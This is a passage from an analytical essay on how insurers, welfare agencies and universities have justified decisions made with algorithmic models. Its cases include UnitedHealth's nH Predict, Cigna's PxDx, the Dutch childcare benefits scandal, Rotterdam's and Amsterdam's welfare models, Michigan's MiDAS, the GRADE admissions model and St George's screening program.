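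He and colleagues tested the result on eight doctors. Their average dosing error, measured against an expert panel, was 1.14 units without help, 1.01 with the recommended dose and 0.89 when the explanation was added. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant, but the doctors' confidence rose at each stage, from 7.18 to 7.79 to 8.49 on a ten-point scale. In ten further cases, the researchers secretly replaced the explanations with scrambled ones, and the benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, especially among junior doctors. So the doctors were reading the explanations and checking them against medical knowledge, but an explanation could pass that check and still misdescribe the model.

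### Are these explanations rationalisations?

In a 2021 article in *Science*, Boris Babic and co-authors warned doctors against post-hoc explanations, which the article calls "fool's gold", according to Hatherley and colleagues' summary. A second program analyses what the opaque model did and produces a rationalisation that fits. The rationalisation satisfies the doctor's wish to examine the model critically but does not improve her understanding of it.

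Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, but argue that they are still useful. They cite an experiment in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the model's answer alone. The radiologists with heat maps followed the model more often when it was right and overruled it more often when it was wrong. In another experiment, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change if its inputs changed. Hatherley and colleagues argue that doctors who can make such predictions have some causal understanding of the model and can judge how much weight to give it. They also share Zerilli's objection to holding machines to a higher standard than people.

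The charge of rationalisation doesn't fit every method. SmoothGrad's maps, for example, depend on the model's gradients. The charge can be made against a program that draws much the same picture for an untrained network, or a language model that could justify the opposite diagnosis equally well. The constrained insulin explanations fall somewhere in between, because they depend on the dosing model, but the researchers ruled out in advance some of what they could report about it.

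Surrogate models such as LIME's are fitted to the opaque model, so the critics Hatherley and colleagues describe are wrong to say that any match between a post-hoc explanation and the model's reasoning is a matter of chance. The match may be poor, but a hospital can measure it.

Hatherley and colleagues argue that because explanations can improve doctors' decisions, they also help doctors justify them, but improving a decision is different from justifying it. The lung result is good evidence that explanations can improve decisions, though it has to be weighed against Jin's null result and Jabbour's results with biased models. To support the claim about justification, they combine the explanation with what the philosophers Mark Theunissen and Jacob Browning call institutional explanations, which cover who built the system, what data it learned from, what the builders did about bias, and how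 reliable it is. Most of the justification then comes from the institutional explanation. If laboratory tests have confirmed that a model graded 22 of 25 tumours correctly (88%), the surgeon has a good reason to take its answer seriously. A heat map adds to that reason only if it helps her tell whether the model is right about the scan in front of her.

They also make an important concession in a footnote, using the example of a manager who rejects an upgrade because he fears for his own position, but cites a real shortage of money. The shortage is a good justification, but he would still reject the upgrade if the money arrived, so nobody can use his stated reason to plan what to do next.

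Patients apply the reasons they are given to new cases. A woman whose doctor tells her that a mole needs removing because of its irregular border will check the borders of her other moles. If the model behind that advice had responded to a ruler in the photograph, the advice might still be sound, but what she learned from it would be useless. The doctor can avoid this by describing what she herself sees in the mole and saying separately that a program with a known record of accuracy gave the same result, without claiming that the result was based on the same features.

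### A predicted discharge date

A doctor's mistake about a tumour is usually discovered, because the laboratory examines the tissue or the patient gets worse. An insurer that wrongly refuses to pay may never find out, because whether the refusal was correct depends on a judgement about medical necessity, and because the patient often pays for the care, goes without it or gives up.

The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a program from naviHealth, which the American insurer UnitedHealth acquired in 2020. UnitedHealth is the largest provider of Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans through which many older Americans get their public Medicare benefits. When a patient leaves hospital for a nursing home or a rehabilitation centre, nH Predict estimates how many days of care the patient will need by comparing him with about six million earlier patients in a database. The company treats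 the details as confidential, so outsiders can't say exactly what kind of model nH Predict is.

In November 2023 the news outlet STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the program predicted. The same month, families sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. One of the patients was Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, the insurer stopped paying after 19 days of therapy, and his family paid for about another year of care until he died. The complaint also alleges that the company refused to show patients and doctors the program's reports, saying they were proprietary.

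UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The company says the program is a guide that helps staff tell families and carers what support a patient may need, and that its medical directors decide according to Medicare's criteria. If so, the refusal letters faithfully report why coverage was refused. But if staff were working towards the program's predicted date, a letter stating that the patient no longer needed skilled care gave a justification, possibly a good one, for a decision the program had already made.

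No court had settled this when the judge ruled on UnitedHealth's request to dismiss the case in February 2025. He dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the families pursue claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a breach. The surviving claims rest on the plan's documents, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The families may therefore try to prove that a program made them.

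A Senate subcommittee's staff report of October 2024 found that UnitedHealth's plans refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of the process. The figures do not isolate the effect of nH Predict or measure how many of the additional refusals were wrong.

### What successful appeals can show

The complaint's most quoted claim is that the program has a 90% error rate, because more than nine in ten of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed. That reversal rate does not establish the error rate for all refusals. People appeal when they have a strong case, a determined family or a helpful doctor, so the refusals they appeal are probably wrong more often than the rest. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At that rate, 1,000 refusals would lead to about two appeals and two reversals,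 and nobody would re-examine the other 998.

Figures for all Medicare Advantage plans are less extreme. In 2023 the plans refused about 3.2 million requests for advance approval, with or without the help of a model. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals and won, at least in part, 81.7% of the time. This means that about 96 of every 1,000 refusals were at least partly overturned, while 883 were never appealed.

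A better estimate comes from drawing refusals at random and having independent doctors read the files. The inspector general of the US health department did this for a sample from June 2019 and reported in 2022 that 13% of the refused requests for advance approval had met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 90%, but it still means many thousands of people a year. The study covered large insurers' refusals in general and did not single out those made with any particular tool.

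### Signing without reading

The dispute at another insurer, Cigna, concerns PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a program that checks claims against a list and uses no learned model. The list shows which diagnoses Cigna accepts for each test or treatment. If the diagnosis on a claim isn't listed, the claim goes to a company doctor for refusal. Anyone with the list could trace how the program reached its result.

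In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, based on internal documents and interviews, that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former company doctor described signing off refusals in batches of fifty without opening the patients' files. Cigna wrote to one patient that his vitamin D blood test was not medically necessary, and an outside reviewer later reversed the refusal. Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal refusals of one test it was considering adding to the list.

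Cigna called the report misleading. It said that PxDx was simple sorting technology, not artificial intelligence, and that it speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures. It also said that nobody is denied care, because the review happens after treatment. Patients have indeed been treated by then, but they may have to pay the bill themselves.

If ProPublica's account is right, the doctors' signatures added no information, because a doctor who approves a whole batch of refusals approves right and wrong ones at the same rate. Having a readable list didn't change that. "Not medically necessary" suggests that somebody considered this patient's need for the test, but the only reason for the refusal was that a code was missing from a list. A truthful letter would have given that reason, and the patient's doctor could then have sent the missing information.

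Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge allowed part of the case to continue, again because of what the insurer had promised. The plan said a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and the judge found it plausible that leaving this decision to an algorithm contradicted the plan's plain words. Like the Minnesota ruling, this one decided which claims the patients may try to prove.

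### The rules for insurers

If the allegations are true, these letters fell short of what American insurance law already requires. ERISA, the federal statute that covers employers' health plans, requires a plan to give the "specific reasons" for a refusal in language the patient can understand. When the reason is lack of medical necessity, the plan must explain the clinical judgement as it applies to the patient's circumstances, or offer to do so free of charge. A plan that refused a claim over a missing code made no clinical judgement, so it would find that explanation hard to write honestly.

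Medicare Advantage plans have had stricter rules since January 2024. They must base decisions on the patient's medical history, the treating doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes, and a physician or other professional with suitable expertise must review any refusal on medical grounds. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency in charge, issued guidance applying these rules to algorithms. A plan may use a program to help predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end payment because of the prediction alone. Since January 2026, plans have also had to give the requesting doctor a specific reason when they refuse advance approval.

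States have added their own rules. A California law in force since January 2025 forbids insurers to let an AI tool refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or other qualified professional must make that decision. Such laws generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, because ERISA, a federal law, overrides them. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organisation KFF, describes protections spread across federal and state law while Congress was considering AI legislation.

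Nearly all these rules specify who must decide and what that person must consider. A doctor who glances at a file and agrees with the prediction satisfies most of them on paper. An insurer's own records would be better evidence of how decisions were made, because they include the date the program predicted, the date payment stopped and the clinical notes from the days between. If patients who recovered at very different speeds kept losing cover on the predicted day, the decisions were not based on the notes, whatever reasons the letters gave.

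## How have welfare agencies justified decisions made with models?

Several real agencies resemble the invented housing office. More is publicly known about them than about insurers' programs, because regulators, auditors and journalists obtained scorecards, case files and, in two cities, the models themselves. Most of these models picked people for an official to investigate rather than refusing benefits themselves. The official then gave the reason for any decision to cut or stop a benefit.

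### What Dutch officials knew about a flagged family

The Dutch government refunds part of the cost of childcare to parents who work or study. It pays in advance and settles up later, so a mistake can leave a family with a large debt. From 2013 the tax authority's benefits department used a "risk classification model" to choose which claims to check. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the model in its July 2020 report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The department trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect claims. The model gave each claim a score between 0 and 1 by comparing it with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery. Every month the highest-scoring claims went to officials for checking.

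The training also produced a scorecard with the points for each indicator, so anyone with the card could have worked out why a family scored highly. The officials who handled the claims could not see which indicators had produced a score, which made this a case of what Müller calls shallow opacity. The tax authority told the regulator that the official does not know why the system selects a case.

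Keeping the reasons from officials might have made their checks more independent, like Ben's in the first section. But the Dutch officials knew that each file came from a list of high-risk claims, and they didn't know what had raised its score. If the cause was a mistyped nursery address, nobody knew to clear it up with a phone call, so the official had to search the file for anything that might be wrong.

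The rules made it easy to find fault with a claim. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that a missing signature on the childcare contract was enough for the Dutch tax authority to reclaim everything it had paid. Parents who asked what was wrong with their claim, or which evidence was missing, often got no answer. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

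A later official study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), complicates this account. Staff of the benefits agency reviewed 2,400 old files, half of them selected by the model, under the supervision of two outside professors. In the childcare files that the model had selected, officials had sent 448 letters asking for evidence, and 441 of them stated clearly what the parent had to send. Amnesty's evidence of silence came partly from an ombudsman's report on 232 families, who may have fared worse than most. The two accounts are also compatible, because an agency can list the documents it wants without telling a parent why it doubts her claim or what was wrong with the documents she sent.

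The same files show that officials used missing documents as a reason to stop benefits. The law required the agency to send a reminder, and wait, before it stopped a benefit. The sample included 100 childcare claims that the model had selected and officials had stopped. Officials had sent 92 requests for evidence on these claims and received no complete reply to 88 of them, but they sent a reminder in only 6 of those 88 cases. Thirty of the 100 families asked the agency to reconsider, and 21 succeeded. The statement "We did not receive your documents" was probably true in nearly all of these cases, but it was a poor justification for stopping the money because officials had rarely sent the required reminder.

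Another reason the agency recorded, that parents had acted with "intent or gross negligence", rested at least some of the time on the size of their debt. Parents given this label could lose the right to repay in instalments. Amnesty reports that the agency applied it by default to parents who owed more than €3,000 and whom officials had already marked as fraudsters. The agency acknowledges in its study that in some periods a debt above a certain amount led directly to the label. It applied the label to 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare claims that the model had selected.

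Until October 2018, one of the indicators was whether the claimant was a Dutch citizen. The tax authority had told the regulator in July 2017 that it did not use nationality to select these claimants for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits department conceded that the authority's earlier statements had been incorrect or incomplete. The regulator was able to settle the matter because it obtained eight of the scorecards, and it found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The government later replied to Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor, which is hard to take seriously. A letter about a missing signature could be accurate even though citizenship had affected whose signatures officials checked.

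The model was only part of the scandal. It selected more than 80,000 people across childcare and rent benefits, and the government has recognised about 5,500 of them as victims. There are tens of thousands of victims in total, so most must have come to the agency's attention in other ways. The agency's study also found that officials treated families no more harshly after selection by the model than after other checks. But the comparison for rent benefits was unsuitable, and the childcare comparison used families whom the agency already considered risky because they received large sums. At most, the study shows that officials were about equally strict with two groups under suspicion, not how they would have treated a family nobody suspected.

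### Running Rotterdam's model again

Rotterdam's model was much harder to read. Between 2017 and 2021, the city used it to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by the risk that they had broken the rules, and investigated about the top 1,000 each year. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* describes how a group of investigative journalists spent nearly two years obtaining the code and the trained model. They also got the training data, which the city had accidentally left in another file. The model consisted of 500 decision trees, each correcting errors made by earlier ones. Its 315 inputs included caseworkers' comments on people's physical appearance.

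Because the journalists had the model, they could change one fact at a time and see how the scores changed. They took data on thousands of recipients, set everyone to male in one copy and to female in another, and compared the results. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be placed in the high-risk group, and people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely as those with good Dutch. When the journalists changed several facts together, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be in the group as a single Dutch man. A few of the altered profiles were implausible, such as someone over 60 with a small child, but tests on a separate artificial dataset mostly gave similar results.

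Age affected the score more than any other input, and younger people scored higher. But the training data contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880. A letter telling a 25-year-old that the city was investigating her mainly because of her age could have accurately described how the model scored her, and it would have given her good grounds for complaint.

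The city sent no such letters. According to Lighthouse Reports, few recipients realised that a model had scored them, and those it picked had no way to get a meaningful explanation. Some had to produce bank statements, and others had investigators in their homes, reportedly counting toothbrushes. The city justified the checks by saying that the law obliges recipients to report changes in their finances and living situation, and that they have less to pay back if it notices an unreported change sooner. That is a fair reason to check recipients, but it applies to all 30,000 of them and doesn't explain why the city chose these 1,000.

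Nobody outside the city government, including the journalists, could check whether the groups with high scores had in fact broken the rules more often, because the city refused to release the outcomes of past investigations. Rotterdam nevertheless accepted the journalists' main findings. It had reached similar conclusions in its own tests, changed the selection of inputs four times, and suspended the model in 2021 because it could not remove the bias.

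### A readable model in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems from the start. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes Smart Check, a model meant to replace the caseworker who decides which new welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, which also tested the model, learned from internal documents that the city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and reject a higher share of those it investigated.

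The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so that staff could see what raised a score. The model used only 15 inputs and left out age, gender and nationality. One input was the number of addresses on file, as in the invented housing model. Because the city disclosed several versions of Smart Check, the journalists could invent an applicant and trace how it scored her.

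The first version, trained on 3,400 past investigations, was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as other applicants. The city's data scientists corrected this by giving some past cases more weight in training and others less. In internal tests the new version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants alike and was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The city then tested Smart Check on real applications. According to the Municipality of Amsterdam's public register of algorithms, the trial ran from April to July 2023, with the model labelling each application as worth investigating or not and an enforcement officer checking the label. Smart Check processed nearly 1,600 applications, flagged more people than the city had hoped, and was no better than caseworkers at finding those who needed investigation. Bias also returned in the opposite direction,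 with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending about €500,000 by its own rough estimate.

Because the model was readable, the city could give any applicant a faithful explanation of her score, which Rotterdam could not easily have done. But this did not show whether the reasons behind the score were good. The city found the model's weaknesses by comparing its selections with the results of investigations, not by reading it, and could have tested an opaque model in the same way.

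Selection was still unfair after Amsterdam stopped the project and went back to caseworkers. The city's own analysis had shown that caseworkers, too, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, but the city had tried to correct only the model. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why we hold AI systems to a higher standard than people, much as Zerilli does.

### Michigan and Arkansas

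An agency can leave people without usable reasons even when its system isn't a learned model. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a program that looked for fraud in benefit claims. For nearly two years, it could find someone guilty of fraud without any official reviewing the case. Government Technology reports that these findings covered claims dating back to 2007.

One cause of its errors was that the agency spread quarterly wages evenly over the weeks. Employers report wages by the quarter, but people claim unemployment benefit by the week. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses her job and truthfully reports no earnings for the other seven. Spread over thirteen weeks, her wages come to $500 a week, so she appears to have hidden $500 in each week she claimed for.

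The best-known figure about MiDAS, from the headline of Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), is that it was wrong 93% of the time. The figure is genuine, but it covers only cases that the computer had decided alone and the state had since reviewed. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the program had flagged 53,633 cases, the state had reviewed 22,427 of them, and 20,965 of those were not fraud. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results.

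| Cases | Fraud findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first review (2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer alone, final review (2017) | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer first, then an investigator, final review (2017) | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency reversed about 70% of the findings across the two groups in the final review. The review left out 4,955 cases that people had already appealed.

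A reversal also did not always mean that the person had been entitled to the money. The agency stated that in most of the reversed cases the claimant had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. This seems to conflict with its earlier notice, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which attributed 72% of the reversals up to then, among cases that staff had handled, to averaged wages. Perhaps many cases involved both an overpayment and averaged wages. Either way, the 93% measures false accusations of fraud, not the share of people MiDAS wrongly flagged as overpaid.

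The 44% figure is more useful for judging human review, because it is the share of accusations that the agency later withdrew even though an investigator had been involved. It doesn't show that investigators halved the error rate, since the computer may have sent them different kinds of case. It also leaves out everyone whom an investigator cleared, so it can't show how often investigators overruled the program.

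People accused by MiDAS had little chance to point out the mistake. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give them proper notice, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The agency could have fully explained its calculation by writing "We divided your wages by thirteen", and almost anyone who had lost a job halfway through a quarter would have seen the error.

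Arkansas also used written rules. In 2016 the state stopped letting nurses decide how many hours of home care to give disabled people on Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. Instead, a nurse entered the answers to a long questionnaire, and a formula assigned the person to a level of care with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, whose story the journalist Colin Lecher told in *The Verge* in 2018, has cerebral palsy. She lost 24 of her 56 weekly hours although her condition had not improved, and nobody explained what had changed. Lawyers later forced the state to defend the formula in court, which revealed that the software did not handle cerebral palsy correctly. A judge blocked the formula in 2018 because the state had not properly notified the public about it.

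In both states, disclosing the rules would have been enough to expose the error, because a person can read a rule and see that it is wrong. To learn as much about Rotterdam's model, the journalists needed the city to hand over a working copy, and then had to run it on thousands of altered records.

### The defence that a model only selects

Agencies that use learned models often say that the models don't make the decisions. The Dutch agency says that its model made no automatic decisions about entitlement and that officials always assessed the selected claims by hand. If that is right, the reason given in the decision letter is the official's, and the model's score needs no explanation.

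In *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, advised the finance ministry on whether selection can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, the provision at issue in the SCHUFA case. In August 2025 it urgently asked the ministry, in *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), to have the tax service plan how to test its selection tools against that article. The request implies that selection could sometimes count as a decision. The tax service delivered a plan in December, and the authority assessed it in *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026).

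The defence also depends on whether the investigation could clear people. It fails where MiDAS acted alone, because there was no investigation. The other agencies cleared some of the people they investigated, but in very different proportions. The Danish figure comes from Amnesty, as reported in Fortune's *Denmark renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024). It concerns a model used to find people who have moved abroad, which relies heavily on nationality.

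| Who chose the cases | Share cleared | Meaning of "cleared" |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch benefits model | 30–40% | Benefit not reduced or stopped |
| Rotterdam's model | about 68% (estimate) | No breach of the rules, deliberate or not |
| Amsterdam's caseworkers | more than 50% | No evidence of wrongdoing |
| Denmark's "Model Abroad" | 90% | No fraud |

The Rotterdam figure is an estimate because the city did not release the actual figure. Random checks there found irregularities in about 21% of recipients, and according to internal documents, the model was 50% better than random selection. If that means it found irregularities one and a half times as often, about 32 of every 100 people it picked had broken a rule and 68 had not.

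A high share cleared suggests that investigators were willing to disagree with the model, but also that the model was inaccurate. A low share is harder to interpret. The Dutch model has the highest apparent accuracy in the table, with 60–70% of the claims it selected ending in a cut or a stop, but that includes cases where an official stopped a benefit because a parent had not answered a letter. If such cases went back into the training data as examples of incorrect claims, the model would have learned to select families who don't answer letters. The Dutch figures also lack a baseline like the one Rotterdam's random checks provide for judging its model.

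An investigation can harm people even when it clears them. New claimants in the Netherlands waited for their money until the official had finished investigating. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser in Amsterdam and a former fraud investigator, said that when an investigation there finds nothing, the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

The way a city selects people for investigation can treat groups unequally even if every investigation is accurate. Suppose 20% of the people in each of two groups have made a mistake in their claims, and investigators find every mistake and never invent one. The city investigates 250 of the 1,000 people in one group and 50 of the 1,000 in the other, then cuts the benefits of 50 people in the first group and 10 in the second. Each of the 60 letters gives a true and sufficient reason, so a judge who read any one of them would find nothing wrong. The fivefold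 difference comes entirely from the selection. Rotterdam's model had a gap of about that size between migrant mothers and single Dutch men.

Welfare agencies have a reasonable answer to some of the criticism. They can't check everyone, so they have to select people somehow, and Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased too. Random selection would treat groups equally, but it would find fewer mistakes and disturb more people who had made none. An agency may be able to defend a model on those grounds, but it would have to do so openly, with figures on whom the model selects and how many of them turn out to have done nothing wrong. An official's letter about a missing document doesn't provide that information.

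Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* argues for justifying whole systems and is sceptical of explanations addressed to individuals. A counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have changed the decision. If her income depends on making that change, she has little choice but to comply, and she doesn't learn whether the requirement makes sense. In Pamuk's view, this gives her more power to reach her goal but also gives the state more power over her. A Rotterdam recipient who learned that better Dutch would have spared her a home visit would know how to get a different result from the model. But the public can ask whether the city should use language at all if it knows that poor Dutch more than doubled the risk of selection. The Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification* (2026), a policy memo on Medicaid, similarly argues that enforcement still relies on individual complaints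 although the harm often appears only as a statistical pattern.

Pamuk is right that the selection has to be judged as a whole. But a parent whose childcare money has stopped also needs to know what the official found wrong in her own file so that she can write her appeal, and she can't learn that from figures about the system.

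## How have universities justified admissions decisions made with models?

A welfare agency has to pay everyone who qualifies, so a refusal letter must at least name a condition the claimant failed to meet. A university with limited places turns away many people who meet every condition, and its criteria are broad. A committee can cite academic strength if it prefers an applicant with excellent grades and little research experience, or research potential if it prefers her rival. It can describe either choice as a judgement of the whole person, and may sincerely believe it. But this explains very little to the rejected applicant, because the committee could have said the same about the opposite choice.

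Many applicants do not get even that much. Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988) records that when an MP asked about bias in medical admissions, the British government replied that admissions procedures were a matter for the institutions, within the law. The legal rights to reasons described earlier can cover admissions, but a university may avoid some of them by insisting that people make its decisions.

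### GRADE

The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a model called GRADE (GRaduate ADmissions Evaluator) to help it choose doctoral students. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) built it after applications had almost tripled since the early 1990s, and trained it on the department's decisions about 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012. It therefore learned to predict whether the committee would admit an applicant, rather than how well the applicant would do.

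GRADE added up a weight for each feature of an application and turned the total into a probability. Training reduced all but 58 of the 427 weights to zero, and the developers chose this method partly because people could read the result. The department could see that undergraduate grades, test scores and the applicant's previous university mattered a great deal. A university's weight depended partly on how often the committee had admitted its graduates before. Words such as "best" and "research" in letters of recommendation raised the score, while "good" and "programming" lowered it. The developers left out the applicant's statement of purpose because it did not improve the predictions.

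In 2013 GRADE scored 588 new applications on the reviewers' scale of 0 to 5. The department had normally given every file at least two full reviews, but now it required a full review only for the 148 files with scores in the middle. The other 440, 27 likely admissions and 413 likely rejections, needed only a "check", in which a reviewer looked for things the model could not take into account, such as publications, awards and the reputation of the letter writers. A reviewer who agreed with the model's score could move on after about four minutes without entering one, but disagreeing meant doing a full review and took about twenty minutes or more. Waters and Miikkulainen estimate that the committee spent 145 hours on reviews instead of 549, a saving of 74%.

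Each score came with a list of the applicant's two strongest and two weakest attributes. To measure the strength of her grades, for example, the program replaced them with each other applicant's grades in turn:

strength = predicted chance of admission − average predicted chance with other applicants' grades

If the model gave her a 30% chance, but an average of 18% when her grades were replaced with other people's, her grades counted as a strength of 12 percentage points. The list was faithful to the model because it came from running the model on altered files. But like a SHAP contribution, it depended on the comparison group, so the same grades could be a strength one year and a weakness the next.

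The list appeared as a comment beside the score, in the same place where human reviewers explained their scores to colleagues. A reviewer inclined to agree with GRADE therefore had a justification before opening the file. Steve Rolston, chair of physics at the University of Maryland, told Inside Higher Ed that seeing a low score would inevitably bias the reader. The experiments on people who follow a machine's advice support his worry.

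Reviewers did exercise some judgement, however. Of the 440 files, 362 received only a check, so about 78 must have gone on to a full review, because a reviewer disagreed or the file was close to the cutoff. Reviewers also gave middling scores to some applicants whom GRADE had rated very low. They were using information that the model lacked, which makes their checks better than Anna's in the housing office.

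In a 2012 trial, the committee did not see GRADE's output. It dropped a file after one full review only if the reviewer and the model both favoured rejection, which cut the number of reviews by 24%. In 2013, full reviews per applicant were about 70% lower than in 2011. Much of the extra saving came from letting reviewers start from the model's answer.

### What agreement with past committees can justify

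GRADE correctly predicted 87.1% of the decisions in 2013. The committee admitted only 92 of the 588 applicants, so a program that rejected everyone would have been right 84.4% of the time. Waters and Miikkulainen acknowledge that the accuracy figure means little by itself, and they put more weight on the finding that GRADE could identify about half of the rejected applicants with almost no mistakes.

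A "mistake" here means that the committee admitted someone whom GRADE would have rejected. But in 2013 the committee had seen GRADE's scores and gave most low-scoring files only a quick check. If the committee missed a promising applicant in that check, GRADE's prediction that she would be rejected counted as correct. Her file could also have trained later versions to reject similar applicants, since the developers expected to add each year's decisions to the training data.

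The comparison of scores has a similar weakness. GRADE came within 0.2 points of the human score on 40% of files, and human reviewers came that close to each other on 50.3%. Waters and Miikkulainen treated an accepted check as exact agreement. Since more than 60% of the files received only a check, the 40% presumably leaves those files out and covers the cases that were hardest to agree on. The rate of agreement between reviewers suggests that the committee was not very consistent either, which limits how much anyone could gain by copying it.

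A department could use a model's high agreement with past decisions to show that it treats this year's applicants much as it treated last year's, and such consistency is part of fairness. But agreement cannot show that either year's decisions were good. Rolston made this point by comparing GRADE with a program that finds dogs in photographs, whose answers anyone can check. An admissions decision has no obvious correct answer. The department could have compared scores with how admitted students later fared, though it would have learned nothing about the applicants it rejected.

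When GRADE's developers, Waters and Miikkulainen, included applicants' gender, ethnicity and national origin as inputs, the model gave all of them zero weight, and the developers concluded that the department's decisions were based on academic merit. That conclusion is too strong, because the training method removes any feature that adds little to the others. A zero weight can mean that the information is already present elsewhere, for example in the name of a women's college or the wording of a letter, or that an effect was too weak to detect in fewer than 1,500 cases. Manish Raghavan, who studies algorithmic bias, was surprised that nobody seemed to have compared GRADE's scores across groups, which would have been a more direct test.

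People with access to the model could read it, but the public learned little about GRADE until the department had stopped using it. The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020) reports that the university would not say whether it had told applicants that an algorithm screened them.

The university gave two different reasons for dropping GRADE. On 1 December 2020, a day after a physics student's criticism had spread on Twitter, the department tweeted that it had phased GRADE out because such systems can encode bias. A few days later, the university attributed the decision to changes in data and software that had made GRADE hard to maintain. In a statement published by Texas Standard, its Graduate School added that GRADE had never made admissions decisions, because at least one faculty member evaluated applicants at every stage. The two reasons may both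 be true, but the department had stopped using GRADE early that year and publicly cited bias only when people were complaining about it.

### A program that exposed its selectors

St George's Hospital Medical School in London had automated its selection three decades earlier. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote the program after studying how the school's selectors chose whom to interview, so it was not an opaque learned model. He hoped to save work and remove inconsistencies. *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, reports that he adjusted the program until, by 1979, its results correlated 90–95% with the selectors' gradings. By 1982 it did all the initial selection.

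The program gave worse scores to women and to people it classed as non-European from their surname and place of birth. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, had written to the dean several times to ask how it chose students. Collier (2020) recalls in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* that the dean told him he would not understand the program. In November 1986, Collier passed an office where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications. He asked Evans to enter one applicant as a white man, and the score was 19, good enough for an interview. When Evans entered the same applicant as a non-white woman, the score was 37, which meant rejection.

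Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found it guilty of discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or origin. The school accepted the findings and later offered places to three people it had rejected.

The correlation of 90–95% measured how well the program copied the selectors, including their discrimination, though in 1982 it would have looked like excellent evidence to justify the program. The editorial stresses that the program reflected an existing bias and did not introduce a new one. When people made the selections, each selector could say he had weighed the whole application, but once the rule was in a computer, Collier could test it in a few minutes.

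This may be why the scandal happened at St George's rather than elsewhere. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, and the editorial presented this as more worrying than reassuring because of what it implied about the other schools. Automation made the discrimination easier to prove but did not prompt anyone to investigate. A senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. When Evans raised concerns in 1984, his manager told him to keep them confidential.

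Collier's test would not have worked on GRADE, which had no entry for sex or race to change. A tester would have had to change the college, the letters and any other possible proxies for sex or race, or compare the scores of whole groups.

### Grades without an exam

England's 2020 exam grades came from a formula, not an opaque learned model, and the exams regulator, Ofqual, published it on results day. Universities base most offers to English pupils on A levels, exams usually taken at 18. When the pandemic closed schools, the government cancelled the exams and asked for grades that followed a similar pattern to earlier years. Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject.

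Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) sets out how the model predicted the share of a school's pupils who would get each grade or better:

P = c + r(q − p)

Here c is the share who did so at that school in recent years. The term q is the share that national data would predict from the earlier exam results of this year's pupils, and p is the same prediction for the past pupils, so q − p shows whether this year's group is stronger than usual. The factor r shrinks the adjustment if some of those earlier results are missing.

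In Ofqual's worked example, 42.7% of a school's past pupils had got a B or better, and the group of 2020 was slightly stronger:

42.7% + 0.89 × (43.7% − 38.3%) = 47.5%

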